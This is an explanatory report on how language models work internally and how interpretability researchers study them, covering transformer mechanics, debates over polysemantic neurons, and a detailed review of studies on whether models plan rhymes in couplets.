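# Code, poetry and mathematics by AI models whose inner workings are not understood

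## What is known and unknown about how a language model works

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks a piece, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic make these programs by training an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Language models now do skilled work, such as porting Bun, a tool that many developers use to run JavaScript, from one programming language to another. They write verse in a named metre on request. In 2026 they produced proofs for research problems that mathematicians had not solved.

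How AI models write code and poetry and do mathematics is mostly unknown, even though their arithmetic is open to inspection. Anyone with a copy of a model can print every number in it and follow every multiplication that produces a line of verse. But except in a few small cases, nobody can explain what process those multiplications carry out.

People understood how older programs worked. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, simulated positions up to 12 moves ahead and gave each one a value. Its makers had programmed that ability in directly, as OODA Loop's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, and his co-author write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of any number inside it. No engineer can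 do that for a language model, because of how such models are trained.

### Training finds the procedure, and no person writes it

A model's parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training. A single modern system has hundreds of billions of them, according to TechSpot. Nobody knows good values in advance, so developers start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. The model then predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a real passage, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

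The nudge has an exact definition. If the model gave the correct token probability $p$, its error on that guess is $L=-\log p$. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. For each parameter $\theta$, calculus gives the slope $\partial L/\partial\theta$, which is how fast the error would change if that one number moved. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step downhill:

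$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the name of the method is gradient descent.

The training objective rewards only lower prediction error, so a tidy procedure and a tangled one that predict equally well score the same. *Do we understand how neural networks work?* by SE Gyges illustrates this with addition. A network cannot memorise every possible sum, so to predict text like "73+37=110" well, it needs some way of actually adding. The objective doesn't specify which way, and gradient descent arrives at one without producing an explanation of it, so researchers have to reverse engineer a network that their own colleagues made.

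### One token's path

Nearly all language models use the transformer architecture. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it provides real sizes for an example of how a transformer processes a token. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model predicts the next word at the last token, "is", so the example follows that token.

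The model first looks up the token in a table that has a row of 1,600 numbers, called an embedding, for each of about 50,000 tokens. It then adds the token's embedding to another 1,600 numbers that encode the token's position in the text. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it.

GPT-2 XL then applies 48 layers, each in two steps. The opening step is attention, which is the only way for information to move between positions. Each of a layer's 25 attention heads computes three short lists from the residual stream at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $i$, a head scores each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by multiplying query and key together, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and brings back the weighted mixture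 of values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. If the weight on "Dallas" is large, the stream at "is" receives information that the stream at "Dallas" held. A further table of parameters converts the output back to 1,600 numbers before the head adds it.

The MLP comes next and works on one position at a time. In this model, each layer's MLP consists of 6,400 neurons, for a total of 307,200. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple curve to get one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a push in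 a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the context.

After the last layer, the model compares the stream at "is" with a stored list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token $t$ a score $z_t$, which the model converts to a probability $p_t=e^{z_t}/\sum_s e^{z_s}$. If the model gets the answer right, " Austin" has the highest probability. The program appends " Austin" to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next token.

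Apart from some rescaling between steps, these are all the model's operations, and none of them is specific to Texas. The model would use the same operations in the same order to write a sonnet or a sorting function. Whatever leads it to answer "Austin" is in the values of its parameters.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Anthropic found that only a few neurons in language models stand for a single concept, as a neuron for Texas would. The vast majority respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, and researchers call them polysemantic. Earlier work on image models, between 2014 and 2020, had made the search for single-concept neurons seem promising. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a neuron from that work that detected cars by combining other visual signals with the output of wheel-detecting neurons below it.

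The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. Suppose, for example, that a model must store three concepts in two numbers. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only concept A is present, reading along A's direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives $\cos 120^\circ=-0.5$, which a neuron can clip to zero, so the model recovers A perfectly. If A and B are both present, reading along either one's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when concepts rarely occur together. This is true of most concepts, and a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for far more than 1,600 directions that barely interfere with one another.

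This makes the numbers harder to interpret. At least one of the two numbers in that example changes for all three concepts, so a reader cannot tell from its value alone which concept is present. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features (directions that stand for something recognisable) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

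In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish this account, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He re-examined the most famous polysemantic neuron, one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that it detects V-shapes. He argues that most seemingly jumbled neurons have a similar explanation. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks arbitrary without that history. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

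Those two percentages come from different models and different measures, and the blogger thezvi warns against comparing them directly in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, though perhaps still an imperfect one. The 2023 figure for GPT-2 XL was 1.7%, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning.

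Two other papers from November 2026 report similar results. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, though they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

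Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The number of neurons is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took the 2.9% allowance as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. Bigger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Readable neurons would be an improvement over unreadable ones, but a person could not take in a list of 286,000 contributions to one token as an explanation.

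### Four things people mean by understanding the model

A good deal of the argument over whether anyone understands these systems comes from people using the word differently.

Some people take understanding a language model to mean knowing its architecture and training method. Researchers understand language models completely in that sense because, as Gyges says, they could not make a network without knowing the mathematics for making one.

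Others take understanding a model to mean being able to predict how well it will do. Average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as models and their training data grow, so developers can forecast it before they pay for training. Particular skills are harder to predict. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge said that nobody would know what GPT-5 could do until OpenAI had trained and tested it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, added that even in hindsight it is hard to say why certain abilities appeared when they did. Even a perfect forecast would not explain how a model produces its answers, just as a chess player's rating predicts results well but does not show how the player finds moves.

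A third meaning is being able to read information out of the model, for example by using the numbers at some layer to tell whether a passage is harmful.

Most of this report is a search for mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation identifies which internal parts cause an output and how, well enough to predict what will happen when someone changes the parts or the input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the researchers who set out this programme for transformers in 2021, who compared it to turning a compiled program back into source code that a human can read. Someone can know a model's architecture, forecast its scores and read facts out of its activations without having a mechanistic explanation.

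### The tools

Researchers can easily record the numbers inside a language model, but those numbers explain little about how it works. Quanta Magazine compares this data to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and notes that it still doesn't let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. Most of the useful tools therefore change part of the model or fit a simpler model to the recorded numbers.

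A **probe** is a simple classifier that takes in a model's internal numbers. To build one for harmful text, a researcher collects passages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, records the residual stream $x$ for each, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot x+b$ is positive only for the harmful ones. If the probe also works on new passages, the residual stream contains information that distinguishes harmful text from harmless text.

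**Activation patching** copies some of a model's internal numbers from one run into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", replacing a few numbers in the second run with those from the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those numbers carried the information that determined the city. Researchers have used this method to find where a model stores certain facts.

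**Steering** means turning a feature up or down while the model runs. Anthropic found a feature in Claude that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, and the model began to mention the bridge in conversations on any subject. This is strong evidence that the feature is related to the bridge.

In **ablation**, researchers switch off a component of a model to see what is lost. In 2024, many models wrongly ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce examined a small one, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and found strong activity in neurons associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky writes that he applauded, and adds that the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

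A **transcoder** is a second network that researchers train to imitate a model's MLPs. It receives the same input as an MLP and must reproduce the output, but it has to do so through a large stock of features of which only a few may be active at once. That restriction tends to pull apart concepts that share neurons. In the Dallas prompt one might find, in place of hundreds of half-meaningful neurons, a feature that is active when the text concerns Texas. (A sparse autoencoder, the older tool behind Anthropic's 30 million features, does the same for a snapshot of the activations and leaves the computation between snapshots alone.)

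An **attribution graph** is a diagram of which features activated which others for one prompt. In Amodei's example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and then "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". The model that Anthropic studied therefore reaches the answer in two steps, first the state and then its capital. If it had memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin as a single fact, the graph would not include a "Texas" feature.

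A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it, a limitation the other tools mostly do not share. Suppose the residual stream contains a signal of strength $s$ along some direction $u$, so that $x=su+\text{(everything else)}$. A probe can line up with $u$ and recover $s$ almost perfectly. But if every later component takes its input along directions at right angles to $u$, then $s$ could double or vanish without changing the output. This can easily happen by accident. The embedding identifies the word, so it carries every fact that follows from the word's identity, including the number of letters in it, whether or not any later layer uses that fact.

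A probe can show only what information is present in a model, not whether the model uses it. Shone and Dunlap tested methods that developers use to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of them appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so that it stays in the model but no longer affects the answers. They also describe a neuron in Llama that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates never mentions John, which shows that describing what a neuron responds to can leave out what it contributes.

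To show that a model uses $s$, researchers have to change $s$ and watch the output, but even this can mislead. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function, so an unchanged output does not prove that the part was unused. In other cases, researchers had strong evidence that a concept was stored in one place, yet they could change what the model produced about it by editing somewhere else.

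### What researchers and developers concede

The people who build language models say they do not understand mechanistically how the models work. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work," Amodei wrote in 2025, calling this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He said that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) reported that none of the AI companies dispute this lack of understanding.

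In September 2026, after a year of faster models, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, still told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours the way they can with ordinary software: "you're sort of growing it." The same article quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, saying that auditing models is getting really hard and will need new techniques, perhaps ones based on interpretability. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that no one fully understands "the consequences of this", but his remark is about AI's effects on the world and is not evidence about how models work. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, written a month later in response to Cammarata, compared the situation to the early steam engine, which people knew worked long before they had the thermodynamics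 to explain how.

These admissions are believable, although the people making them may benefit from them. Amodei's essay also argues for export controls on chips and for more spending on interpretability, which his company uses to market itself, and a machine can seem more impressive if its makers don't understand it. The best reason to believe the admissions comes from a firm that had an interest in denying them. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false, and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the Senate, acknowledged when pressed that it was not true.

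Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI", a way to examine a model's inner workings, within five to ten years. He worried that AI might advance too quickly to leave that much time.

### Is the mathematics already the explanation?

A sceptic can object that there is nothing left to explain, because the model is a mathematical function whose every term is available, and anyone with enough patience could work out the next token by hand. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, holds a narrower and more careful version of this view. Very large models seem to defy the textbook rule that a model with too many parameters will fit its training data and fail on anything new. Her group argued that the puzzle comes from measuring complexity by the number of parameters, and that with a better measure classical statistics may be able to explain the results. She grants that much remains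 unexplained about how models change as they grow, but thinks the mathematics needed to explain it already exists. Even if she is right, that would explain why large models generalise at all, but not the procedure by which one of them arrives at the answer "Austin".

Yudkowsky and his co-author answer the sweeping version of the claim with the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics governs every atom of it, but a person who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears and has good reason to roll their eyes at an answer about quantum fields. Gyges makes the same complaint about the phrase "just statistics", comparing it to saying that rivers are just water, which tells you almost nothing about any given river. Someone who knows only the arithmetic has to run the model on a slightly different prompt to learn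 what it will do, and an explanation ought to make some of those runs unnecessary.

"Black box" is a poor name for a system whose numbers are all visible. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) distinguishes being unable to look inside a model, as when a customer only exchanges text with it over the internet, from not yet fully understanding what is there, which is everyone's situation. Similarly, biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

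Some writers argue that language models can never be fully explained. Cheng (2026) offers a proof in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng reasons that a full explanation would be a set of readable rules, and therefore an expert system, the kind of hand-written program that dominated AI in the 1980s. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no full explanation exists. The comparison with the 1980s is the weak step, because those systems held the rules that experts could put into words in interviews. Their failure shows that such rules were not enough, but it is little evidence about rules that someone might recover by analyzing a trained network's internals.

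Gyges has a more modest worry that is harder to dismiss. If training has removed all waste from a network, the shortest correct account of some behaviours may be the network itself, which no one could hold in mind. This may well be true of some behaviours and not others. Anthropic's researchers found a short account, at least in outline, of how a model names the capital of Texas, and another of how it chooses a rhyme, which looks much less mechanical.

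## How models find a rhyme

To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to write a second line that makes sense and rhymes with the first. It cannot go back to change a word, so an early choice can spoil the ending. If the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model begins the second with "He chewed it slowly, feeling very", nearly every word that could complete the sentence will fail to rhyme.

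A model might find a rhyme by improvising, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that suits both the meaning and the sound. Or it might plan, settling on a word such as "rabbit" before it starts the line and choosing the earlier words so that the line can end with it. The finished couplet doesn't show which method the model used, since both can produce the same text.

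A model trained to predict the next token can learn to prepare for a rhyme in advance. Attention lets the position just before the rhyme use information stored at earlier positions, so training on the rhyme word also adjusts the parameters that produced that information. Gradient descent can therefore favour storing information at the start of a line that helps predict the last word, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. Knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to tell whether it does this, so researchers have had to examine its internal workings.

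### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, the heading "A rhyming couplet" followed by the carrot line. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When the team traced an attribution graph back from "rabbit", important parts of it ran through the line break at the end of the first line, a token the model processes before it writes "His". They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining just before the last word to make "rabbit" the most probable token.

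In rough outline, the graph shows that features active at the "it" of "grab it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it" or "eet". These activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. At "starving", the sixth word of the new line, the candidate features activate others that raise the probability of "rabbit" as the next token. A fuller version of the graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, which may be why the model matched both syllables of "grab it".

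An attribution graph describes a transcoder that stands in for part of the model, so the team tested the account by intervening in Claude itself. At one position at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem, and measured how the probabilities for the last word changed. Only the change at the line break had any effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them could have no effect elsewhere. But the team could add "green" anywhere, and adding it right before the rhyme had no effect.

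If the model plans, the plan should also influence the words before the rhyme. The team drew a second graph for "like", in the middle of the line, and found the same "rabbit" features at the line break. In this graph, they promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which can link somebody's hunger to a rabbit through a comparison. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose different wording that could end in "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

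They then tried this on a random sample of 25 poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break and letting the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line had ended in "night". With "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". Both lines build up sensibly to their last word, but neither rhymes with "light" any more. This would be hard to explain if the model chose its last word by checking the sound of the first line when it got there. (One of the successes that the team prints ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal at least as much as for the word.)

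The 70% figure measures how often Claude follows a plan that somebody has inserted, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder, which has 30 million features, may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may sometimes write without a plan.

The study has other limits. Attribution graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they cannot show why a later position attends to the line break. The team tested the intervention at different positions in only one poem. The model and the transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the exact experiment. Four later studies looked for the same thing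 in open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### What counts as planning

Researchers who disagree about whether models plan often mean different things by the word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a strict definition. (Ameisen also worked on the rabbit study.) Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens. It engages in latent planning if it holds an internal representation of some later token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

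- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context in which $t$ fits.

Both conditions concern causes, so being able to read a coming word from the residual stream with a probe does not show that a model meets them. If a model is writing out "0, 2, 4, 6", a probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

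Backward planning requires a model's representation of a later word to influence the words leading up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and switching off that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write the token in between, "is", whether or not it knew the capital, so this example doesn't meet the requirement. In the rabbit couplet, by contrast, the "rabbit" features also helped to produce the earlier word "like".

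The shortest thing a model could plan is a single word. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" according to the word that follows, so a model has to take into account a noun it hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen used openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five did well when "a" was correct, but "a" is much more common than "an". The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

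In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" is active before the article and activates features for saying "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the models made more mistakes on "an". Multiplying the features by five where a model had failed corrected many of the failures. Neither change affected "a" much, presumably because a model can produce "a" by default.

Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and isn't planning at all. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a different task. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the coming number is 1, and "is 1" is much less likely to be a single unit. The larger models did this using similar features. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The method worked less well for the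 Spanish articles "el" and "la", because the features for the coming noun responded to its English name, which has no grammatical gender.

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found planning of this kind in all 23 open models they tested. When they steered a model's answer from "elephant" towards "whale", for example, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. They also told Gemma3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, that there were 7 keys and that 4 were lost, and asked how many were left. Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and then "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never went on to write "1". So the steering had affected the coming number as well as the verb, at least for that prompt. Across the whole set of questions, it changed the number only occasionally.

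Planning a word ahead therefore seems fairly common. A couplet requires much more planning, because the rhyme may be eight tokens away and many sequences of words can lead to it.

### Where open models store the rhyme

In the rabbit couplet, the candidate words were present at the line break. Maar and colleagues looked for something similar in their 23 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. They took ten rhyme families, meaning groups of words that all rhyme with one another, and collected 85 first lines ending in each. For each family they averaged the residual stream over those lines at one layer and one position. To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they added the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged:

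$$s_{A\to B}=1.5\,(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)$$

Adding this vector at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most of the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the natural one. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The result at the last word is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. When an improvising model reaches the end of the second line, it can get the required sound by attending to the last word of the first. Changing the stream there so that "pain" resembles "sick" will therefore make the model rhyme with "sick". The steering typically worked in the lower layers, where the stream is still close to the word's own embedding, so the intervention is much like editing the prompt. An effect at the line break is more interesting because no rhyming word stands there, so attention heads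 must have moved the information to that position.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether the rhyme is readable at the line break and whether the model uses it there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 (Google) and Llama-3 (Meta) families. To test whether the rhyme was readable, they trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the residual stream at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. The probes did far better in couplets than in ordinary prose, where a probe that looks eight tokens ahead does no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

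Ma and Rui also found that the rhyme was harder to read at the first word of the new line than at the line break. The gap between the two positions grew with model size and was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Taken alone, these probe results might suggest that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

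Activation patching suggests otherwise. Ma and Rui wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They ran a model on the "fright" version but replaced the residual stream at the line break with the one from the "fear" version. If the model takes its rhyme from the line break, the second line should rhyme with "fear".

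In Gemma-3-27B, patching layer 33 redirected the rhyme to the other word's family in 63% of samples. The same kind of patch had almost no effect in the other 13 models. Even when Ma and Rui replaced the stream at the line break in every layer at once, they redirected the rhyme in at most 7% of samples in any of the 13. In the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, this redirected the rhyme in 2% of samples, while patching the last word of the first line redirected it in 75%.

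Ma and Rui also found how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, patching the first line's last word redirects the rhyme, while patching the line break does not. This reverses around layer 30. They traced the change to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which direct at least 95% of their attention from the line break to that last word. They computed the output these five heads would have produced for the other rhyme word, and inserted only that. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole stream. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the MLPs at the line break.

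These figures come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The rate at layer 33 varied from 40% for one pair to 90% for another, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. The finding is more believable because Maar and colleagues singled out the same model using different poems and a different method.

Even in Gemma3 27B, the line break isn't the only source of the rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the line break, and the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention only to the first line's last word, but it failed when they blocked both. The model apparently has the information in both places and can rhyme using either, though its lines led up to the rhyme best when it had both.

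A model can store a rhyme at the line break without using it. Ma and Rui suggest that the information may simply accumulate there. A head at the line break attends strongly to the word just before it and copies some of that word's information, including its sound. If every later position then gets the rhyme directly from the first line's last word, the copy at the line break doesn't affect the output.

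*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the same gap in a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third. At the line break after that word, he copied the whole residual stream, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The two streams differed measurably, so the line break carried some trace of the word before it. But only 11 of the 1,260 fourth lines that the model then wrote used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the copying, and chance could easily explain the difference. The test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

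### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Even in Gemma-3-27B, changing the rhyme by intervening at the line break meets only half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. The model might store only the sound of "fear" at the line break and retrieve it when it reaches the last word. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Qwen-3, on 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time, and its circuit looks much like improvisation. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse become active and cause attention heads to retrieve features for the sound that ended the first line. These stay active until the model produces a rhyming word. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed",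 for example, the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", which rhymes but uses "laid" where English needs "lay".

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some forward planning. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and the new second lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. If the model had built the new lines to lead to the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more often from them than from the original lines, but it found the rhyme about equally often from both.

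Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a similar test. They also cut off the last word, but they removed the first line too, so nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. For instance, they gave a model "And stood for years, enduring every" and checked whether it still supplied "trick" or another word with that ending. All 23 models returned a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, which they estimated from how often words from other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as reliably.

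This is decent evidence that models fit the words before a rhyme to the rhyme, although often only the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they contribute significantly to the prediction at only a few positions, usually late in the line. The line about enduring every trick followed a first line that ended in "brick". When steered towards "-ain", the model favoured "enduring sun and rain", which changes only the last two or three words. In another couplet, the change began much earlier in the line, and "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in golden light".

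Hanna and Ameisen noticed something similar in a small minority of their couplets. Before their largest model wrote "in the night", a feature for saying "night" was sometimes already active. When they added such features to models continuing simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes adapted by writing a whole phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". A model that does this is planning a phrase, which is more than improvising a word but much less than planning a line.

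Jacopin's small models responded differently from Claude to an added word. He ended the prompt at a line break, added a feature for "around" there, and let Gemma 2 2B write the next line. In 703 of 720 samples, the line began with "around". A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends in the poem's own rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues added "green" to Claude, and the lines they print start with words such as "Upon" and "Shelves" and end with "green".

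None of Jacopin's ways of counting showed convincingly that his steering redirected the rhyme. The number of lines ending in the rhyme family of "around" rose from 21 to 38 with steering, but a line that opens with "around" may well repeat it at the end, and that would count as a success. In a recount he had not planned in advance, he excluded every line that contained the added word, and the number fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it.

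### Why the results differ

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism that is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Jacopin tested four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. These results are mostly compatible, because Maar and colleagues also found little effect at the line break in small models. Their evidence for planning in small models comes from the last word of the first line and from the words leading up to the rhyme.

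Size explains some of the remaining differences. Bigger Qwen-3 models are better at choosing "an", and in all three families, probes detect the rhyme at the line break more easily in bigger models. Planning a particular word may also require a larger model than carrying a sound forward does. Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line towards "night" rather than "light", which rhymes with it. They could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, and they suspect steering would work better in a larger model such as Claude. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Jacopin assumes it is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models he studied.

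Hanna and Ameisen plausibly explain why planning would develop late. During ordinary training, a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is still given the real text, which has "an", so its failure to plan doesn't worsen its next prediction. Planning is also hard to learn, because the mechanism for choosing articles doesn't help with writing couplets. A small model can probably reduce its error faster in other ways. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models that learn from their own output, as in reinforcement learning, because such a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

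Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B uses the rhyme at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B, with about eight times as many parameters, does not. Something else about the Gemma models must matter, and Ma and Rui say they don't know what it is. One visible difference is that Gemma has separate tokens for a comma and the line break after it, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. This could conceivably help, but it isn't sufficient, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and show no effect.

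The way researchers find features also affects what they see. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the finished word "rabbit" to whatever had contributed to it. Jacopin had no tools for drawing graphs of these contributions with his transcoders, so he searched for features by the words they promote. That search tends to find features for saying a word immediately, which fits what happened with "around". It would miss a plan stored in some other form.

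The effect of steering can depend heavily on which feature is added. In one of Jacopin's models, replacing the added feature with another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. In his tests with a nearly finished line, steering usually worked only at the last token before the rhyme, but random features also tended to have their strongest effect there. The position where steering has the most effect therefore doesn't reliably show where the model chooses the rhyme.

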